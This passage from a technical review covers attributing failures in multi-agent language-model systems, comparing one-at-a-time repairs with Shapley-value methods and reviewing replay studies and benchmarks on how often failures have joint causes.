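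Pairing each order with its reverse doesn't help if all five votes are wrong, because the third vote in an order is also third in the reverse. Both orders credit the same vote, so half of the tests add nothing. Jansma's general condition is that pairing lowers the variance only if a step's effects in an order and its reverse are negatively correlated. In the regression problems of *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023), pairing often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast, but it helped little when the input variables were poorly conditioned, as happens when some are near duplicates.

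Another option is stratified sampling, which the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes. It divides the orders into groups in which a step has similar effects and samples from each group. For example, one could group them by the step's position, so that every step comes early, in the middle and late equally often.

#### Stored values and early stopping

Different orders sometimes pass through the same set of steps. When the model is deterministic, Jansma recommends storing and reusing the result for that set, since a second run would give the same number. *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't reuse results with language models, because that would make its confidence intervals too narrow.

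Suppose there are only two steps, every set has a failure probability of 0.5, and the developer stores one estimate for each of the four sets from 20 replays. A step's Shapley value combines all four estimates and has a standard error of 0.11. Sampling a thousand orders would reuse the same four estimates, so the standard error would stay at 0.11, but a confidence interval calculated from the differences between orders would become extremely narrow. Storing the estimates is harmless if the developer calculates the interval from the original replays.

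Stopping early means ending an order once v is close to its final value and giving the remaining steps an effect of 0. With few replays, v can look close by chance. If a set has a true failure probability of 0.7, five replays all fail 17% of the time, and the remaining steps would then get an effect of 0 even though together they add 0.3. Stopping early can also miss two late steps with opposite effects, such as a successful check followed by a new error. *Causal Agent Replay* uses a fixed budget instead.

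### What each saving gives up

A developer can group the steps by agent and repair all of an agent's steps together. Five agents give 32 sets, so exact Shapley values take 640 replays at K = 20. This gives values for agents instead of steps, and it can't show that two mistakes by the same agent jointly caused the failure. The developer can then search the steps of the agents that matter. If repairing two agents together rescues the run and each has about ten steps, testing one step from each takes 100 tests, plus 16 for the single agents and pairs of agents. That is far fewer than the 1,379 sets in the table, but it finds only repairs with one step from each agent.

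A dependency graph removes steps that could not have influenced the result. The method of Li and colleagues roughly halved the replays in their experiments. It requires 1 + m + p sets, where m is the number of steps left and p is the number of pairs still worth testing. If half of the 52 steps drop out, m is 26 and p is at most 325, so there are at most 352 sets. Exact Shapley values would still require about 67 million. If the graph is incomplete, the search may miss a necessary repair.

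Limiting the size of the sets saves the most replays when the limit is low, since going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of sets by 17. But it misses every repair that needs more steps than the limit allows, so a limit of two misses the repair for a vote in which three answers need correcting. If no single step or pair rescues the run, one more test that corrects all steps can show whether a larger repair exists. If one does, QuickXplain can look for it with a few dozen further tests.

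Checkpoints save the state of the system before each step, so a replay can begin at the earliest changed step. This reduces the tokens used per replay but not the number of replays. Skipping early steps saves relatively few tokens, because late steps have the longest history to process. If the changed step is equally likely to be anywhere in the run, the saving is about a third. When a pair of steps is changed, the replay must start at the earlier one, and the saving falls to about a sixth. Testing steps in random orders saves almost nothing, because about half of the sets tested change the first step. A checkpoint that omits part of the environment or the random state can make the comparison misleading, as in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test.

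The largest saving comes from having a language model predict which repair would work. In the estimate above, reading a log of 17,837 tokens costs about 1/25 as much as one replay. Repeated replays bring the measured failure rate closer to its true value, but asking the model again doesn't correct a mistake it makes consistently.

A model can also choose which steps to replay first. Pachedzhiev tested a selector that reads the log in parts and picks up to five suspicious steps, using about 56,000 tokens. Testing those five steps and all their pairs would take only 16 sets. The selection contained the labelled step in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, which have no planted faults. Replays can rule out a wrongly selected step, but they can't find a necessary step that the selector missed. For an overdetermined failure, the selection would have to contain every step in a repair set.

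## How much do joint causes matter in real systems?

Testing one change at a time takes far fewer runs than testing combinations, and it misses little if joint causes are rare. The best evidence for this method comes from *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with Shapley values on teams of real language-model agents, without planting any faults. The two methods usually ranked the agents in a similar order.

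The teams worked on four benchmarks. PlanCraft consists of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, WorkBench of office tasks such as scheduling meetings, BrowseComp-Plus of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. Each team had four or five agents with different roles, all running on GPT-5.4, in one of four layouts:

- independent: the agents don't communicate, and the system returns the first successful attempt
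- decentralized: the agents share their findings with each other between rounds
- centralized: an extra agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and writes the final answer
- hybrid: the team has an orchestrator, and the other agents also share findings directly

Lu and colleagues measured the success rate of every possible combination of agents on 100 tasks per benchmark. A team of six has only 63 combinations, so they could calculate exact Shapley values. They compared these with the effect of removing one agent at a time from the full team. In the table, agreement is the rank correlation between the two methods, averaged over the four layouts. A value of 1 means both methods rank the agents in the same order. The token counts cover all four layouts.

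| Benchmark | Agreement | Tokens, one agent at a time | Tokens, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.86 | 81 million | 267 million |
| WorkBench | 0.60 | 23 million | 74 million |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.84 | 710 million | 1,580 million |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.98 | 165 million | 358 million |

Removing agents one at a time was 2.2 to 3.3 times cheaper. The paper's headline range of 2.2 to 11.9 also covers other interventions, and the 11.9 comes from replacing the agents' models on WorkBench.

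The two methods agreed most when the team had an essential agent. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder agent can edit the solution, so every team without it fails. In centralized and hybrid teams, the orchestrator is essential, and the two methods' rankings for removal correlated at 0.78 or more. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every team and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average.

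The rankings differed most on WorkBench, with a correlation of 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralized one. Two of the agents there have the same role, handling customer records and email. If one is missing, the other does its work, so removing either has almost no effect. The Shapley value gives them credit because its calculation also includes smaller teams that contain only one of them.

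These differences hardly affected the decisions a developer would make. On 200 new tasks per benchmark, Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order given by each ranking, and scored the ranking by the success rate averaged over the number of agents changed. A typical score was 0.38. The ranking that needed less computation scored only 0.004 lower than the Shapley ranking on average, and never more than 0.040 lower. With other language models, the two methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings.

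### From whole agents to single steps

This result may not carry over to the steps of one failed run, partly because averaging over many tasks can expose causes that a test on a single run would miss. Suppose solvers A and B each report an old figure in 20% of tasks, independently of each other, and either old figure makes the total wrong. The system then fails in 36% of tasks. Making only solver A reliable lowers this to 20%, an effect of 16 percentage points, and the effect for solver B is the same, so the test finds both solvers. But in 4% of tasks, or one failure in nine, both figures are old. These failures are overdetermined, so correcting only one report doesn't prevent them.

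Removing a useful agent also differs from correcting a faulty step. In these teams, removal lowered the success rate in 91% of cases, so it mostly resembles adding a fault to a clean run. Adding faults one at a time misses conjunctive failures rather than overdetermined ones. For example, the work of the two WorkBench agents remains undone only if both are missing. The good agreement between the rankings is therefore weak evidence about how often single repairs miss an overdetermined failure.

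A team of four to six agents is also easier to analyze than a run of 50 steps. Lu and colleagues wanted to find the most important agents, and a ranking is enough for that. But to repair an overdetermined failure, a developer has to find every member of a repair set. If a ranking gets the first member right but omits the second, fixing only the first leaves the failure in place.

In these experiments, the kind of change mattered more than the number of combinations. Removing the Coder lowered the success rate on LiveCodeBench by more than 0.6 in the independent and decentralized layouts, but giving it a better prompt raised the rate by only 0.02 to 0.03. Lu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one agent to receive a better prompt:

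| How the agent was chosen | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shapley values for removing agents | 44.2% |
| Testing new prompts one agent at a time | 48.0% |
| Shapley values for new prompts | 49.1% |

Switching from removing steps to testing new prompts gained about four points, even with the method that uses fewer tokens. Testing all combinations of new prompts gained about one more point but used almost five times as many tokens. These results give developers who plan to correct steps a reason to test corrections rather than deletions.

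### When a model imagines the removal

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a language model can predict what a team would do without some of its agents, which would make it unnecessary to run the smaller teams. On PlanCraft, the model's predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases. In most of these, it predicted success where the real team failed.

The table compares predicted and real success rates for two judging models on PlanCraft. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as giving every team the average success rate, and negative for predictions worse than that.

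| Layout | GPT-5-mini: R² | GPT-5-mini: rank correlation | GPT-5.4: R² | GPT-5.4: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 | 0.47 | −17.90 | 0.18 |
| Decentralized | 0.78 | 0.72 | −10.21 | 0.56 |
| Centralized | −15.61 | 0.74 | −39.48 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid | −2.16 | −0.08 | −7.79 | −0.06 |

Except in the hybrid layout, the judges' estimates partly predicted which teams would do better, but they were often far too high. The stronger model was a less accurate judge than the smaller one in every layout. Giving the judges a rubric, having them revise their first answer, or taking a vote among three answers did not consistently help. Randomness in the runs explains only part of the gap between the estimates and the real results, since rankings from repeated real runs correlated at 0.76 to 0.86.

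The judges did much better on LiveCodeBench in the independent layout, where R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. There they mainly had to recognise that a team without the Coder can't write a solution. Judging all combinations on PlanCraft by imagined removal cost about $7 per layout, compared with $264 for running them.

Log-reading methods such as FALAT rely on similar guesses. Their error rate could be lower, because the effect of correcting one step may be easier to predict than the effect of losing an agent. But overestimating the effect of a correction would do particular harm in an overdetermined failure, since a judge that wrongly accepts the first correction as sufficient may not look for the second.

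### Repairing single failed runs

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested repairs by replaying failed runs of real multi-agent systems without planted faults. They collected new failures because the published Who&When logs don't contain the saved state that a replay needs. DoVer first splits a failed run into attempts, with a new attempt starting each time the system makes a new plan. For each attempt, a language model picks a likely error and rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent. DoVer then reruns the system three times from the point of each edit.

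The first three rows of the table come from Magentic-One and the last from MathChat, a system for solving math problems. All the agents used GPT-4o. DoVer usually labels an edited attempt inconclusive when the agents did not carry out the edit.

| Source of the tasks | Failed tasks | Edited attempts | Replays that succeeded | Inconclusive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
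| GAIA, tasks in Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other easy tasks | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | not reported |

The success rates are percentages of replays, not tasks. In the second row, DoVer edited four attempts per task on average, which gave each task twelve chances to succeed. The share of tasks with at least one successful replay may therefore be well above 17.6%.

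Some of these successes may be luck. Huang and colleagues found that replaying MathChat's failures on GSMPlus without changes turned 42.1% of them into successes, close to DoVer's 49%, although the two studies may not have used the same model. Luck probably explains less of the GAIA results, because replaying Magentic-One's failures there without changes turned only 2.7% into successes. The model that wrote DoVer's edits also had the correct answer to each task, which a developer often would not have.

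Ma and colleagues report that several different interventions can each repair the same task. This may be because a run can include several attempts, which DoVer separates. If a system makes four attempts at a task, it fails only if all four go wrong. That failure is conjunctive, so making any one attempt succeed prevents it. Systems that retry or check their work should produce many failures of this kind, and changing one step at a time can find their causes. But one attempt may also contain two errors that each ruin it, and a developer then has to correct both for that attempt to succeed. The success rates above don't show how often either happened.

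In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried to repair failed single-agent runs by changing one step. A language model proposed up to three small corrections for each step, and the run counted as repaired if any one correction led to success.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| MBPP | programming | 488 | 41.2% |
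| SealQA Hard | questions that need web search | 146 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp | medical questions that need web search | 335 | 44.5% |
| All four | | 1,299 | 42.7% |

Many of these repairs are predictions. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected programs on MBPP, but on the two search benchmarks they used a language model to predict whether the correction would have worked. For GSM8K, the paper says in one place that the repairs were predicted and in another that they were executed. After checking 30 repairs from each search benchmark by hand, the researchers lowered the repair rates to 19.9% for SealQA Hard and 38.4% for MedBrowseComp.

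The model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the result fell by 6 percentage points on MedBrowseComp and by 21 on SealQA Hard. If the 21-point drop covers the same runs as the table, almost none of the repairs on SealQA Hard would remain. Hiding the answer did not lower the result on the mathematics and programming tasks.

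In most of the repaired runs, there were only one or two steps where a correction could rescue the outcome. Where correcting either of two steps was enough, the failure may have required both mistakes, or the first mistake may have led to the second. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't test which was the case.

### What an unrepaired run can mean

The remaining 57.3% of CausalFlow's runs would include the overdetermined failures and some threshold failures. They could also include single-cause failures that were not repaired, so 57.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of joint failures.

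The method may have selected the wrong step. In one DoVer run, a user asked when a particular train was due to arrive. The model attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. The edit was an instruction to open the file. The agent followed it, and the run failed again.

The agent may also be unable to carry out a good correction. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a paper. The agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three tasks for which its earlier edits had been inconclusive. Bonagiri and colleagues note that no change to an agent's reasoning can help if the information it needs is unavailable.

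A repair can fail because the proposed correction is poor, even when it targets the right step and the agent is capable. Ma and colleagues ran DoVer on the same 26 failed GAIA tasks, changing only the model that ran it. The replays succeeded 11.3% of the time with Qwen3-8B, 16.9% with the larger Qwen3-32B and 17.6% with GPT-4o. Giving Qwen3-8B three examples of good edits raised its rate to 14.3%. Because the failures and their causes stayed the same, these differences show that a repair rate depends partly on how the corrections are generated.

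On MBPP, Bonagiri and colleagues also tried Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it. Self-Refine repaired 80.3% of its failures, almost twice CausalFlow's rate with the same model, so the model could probably have fixed many of the programs that CausalFlow left unrepaired. Some of these programs may have contained several errors that a rewrite could fix together. But a rewrite could also use a different solution, which may work even if the original program had only one error. On the other three benchmarks, Self-Refine repaired fewer failures than CausalFlow.

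The share of failures that no single repair can fix is an upper limit on the share that needs a joint repair. This limit falls as researchers search harder for single repairs. *CausalFlow* used one model to propose corrections and left 57.3% of failures unrepaired, while *ReplayRCA* used 13 models and left 8%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and both studies tested single agents. The limit can also be too low, because a run with two faults may succeed after only one is corrected if the agent happens to avoid the other on replay.

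Correcting all the suspected steps together can help distinguish between some of these explanations. If this fixes the failure when no single correction does, and the difference is too large to be chance, the repair required correcting at least two steps together. If correcting them all also fails, the cause is still unknown.

### What the benchmarks record

Existing labels don't show how much joint causes matter either, because most benchmarks record only one cause per failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* compares five benchmarks, including its own, MP-Bench.

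| Benchmark | What it labels | Who labels it | Views per failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | type of failure in the whole run | people and software | one | 1,600 |
| Who&When | step | experts | one | 184 |
| TracerTraj | step | software | one | 2,500 |
| Aegis | agent | software | one | 9,500 |
| MP-Bench | step | experts | several | 289 |

A single label can hide several errors. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 GAIA runs in Who&When and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In 9 of these, the system had made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In 5, they couldn't clearly assign the error to one agent. For example, an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In 7 of the 14 runs, they found no clear error at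 the labelled step.

This uncertainty also affects the scores of attribution methods. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of cases where the label seemed certain, but in 7% where it did not. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few runs, but they suggest that some apparent errors are reasonable answers that differ from the label.

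MP-Bench keeps the differing answers of three experts, who independently read each of its 289 runs, marked every step they thought had caused the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures show that experts disagree about causes, but they don't measure how common joint causes are. Suppose one expert marks the planner's vague brief and another marks solver A's old figure. They may be describing one mistake and its consequence, two faults that were both needed for the failure, or two faults that would each have been enough to cause it. One of the experts may also be wrong. In an example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another would also accept starting with code, so they disagree about where the run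 went wrong. The experts judged the logs without replaying the runs, so we can't tell from their labels which marked steps need repair.

MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and recommends fixing the steps with the most agreement first. This could mislead a developer facing an overdetermined failure. If all three experts notice solver A's old figure but only one notices solver B's, solver B's report gets a low priority, even though correcting solver A's report alone will not change the result.

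Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly allow for joint errors in *DCFA*, a newer method for reading logs, but still name one step. They keep the usual definition of a decisive error where one exists. If several errors contribute and no single correction is enough, they name the error whose correction reduces the failure most.

This addition applies to overdetermined failures, and it needs a finer measure of failure than right or wrong. In the earlier example, where solver A's figure is 300 too low and solver B's is 500 too low, the rule selects solver B. A developer who fixes only solver B still has a total that is 300 too low. If the total is scored only as right or wrong, the rule gives no basis for choosing between the solvers.

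DCFA estimates the effects of corrections without running the system. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole run. To evaluate a step, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to that point with the original steps after it and simulates the outcome, so it tests several corrections at once. In the overdetermined census failure, the predicted total should become right only when both solvers' reports have been corrected. If DCFA attributes the failure to the step at which the prediction improves, it will identify whichever solver reported last. In the conjunctive version, the prediction should improve as soon as the first of the two faults is corrected.

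Wang and colleagues report that DCFA improves step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. Who&When has only one label per run, so that result doesn't show whether DCFA handles joint errors well.

### What it would take to measure the share

DoVer and CausalFlow test one intervention at a time, and MP-Bench's experts did not replay any runs, so none of the three can show what share of natural multi-agent failures needs a joint repair. Sharma's finding that single effects did not add up in 27.8% of episodes comes from generated faults in deterministic programs, so it can't provide that share either.

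To measure the share of failures with joint causes, researchers would need failed runs they can replay, a good correction for each suspected step, and unchanged replays as a control. They would test the corrections one at a time and then together. They could model the corrections on MP-Bench's notes about what each agent should have done, but they would need saved state as well as a log to run them.

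If about 5% of failures had joint causes, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points would take about 456 failed runs. Testing every step and every pair of steps in those runs, at 52 steps per run and 20 replays per test, would cost about $5.7 million at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier. Testing only five suspicious steps per run, alone and in pairs, would cost about $66,000. The cheaper study would miss joint causes that involve other steps or need three or more repairs, so it would give a lower limit on the share.
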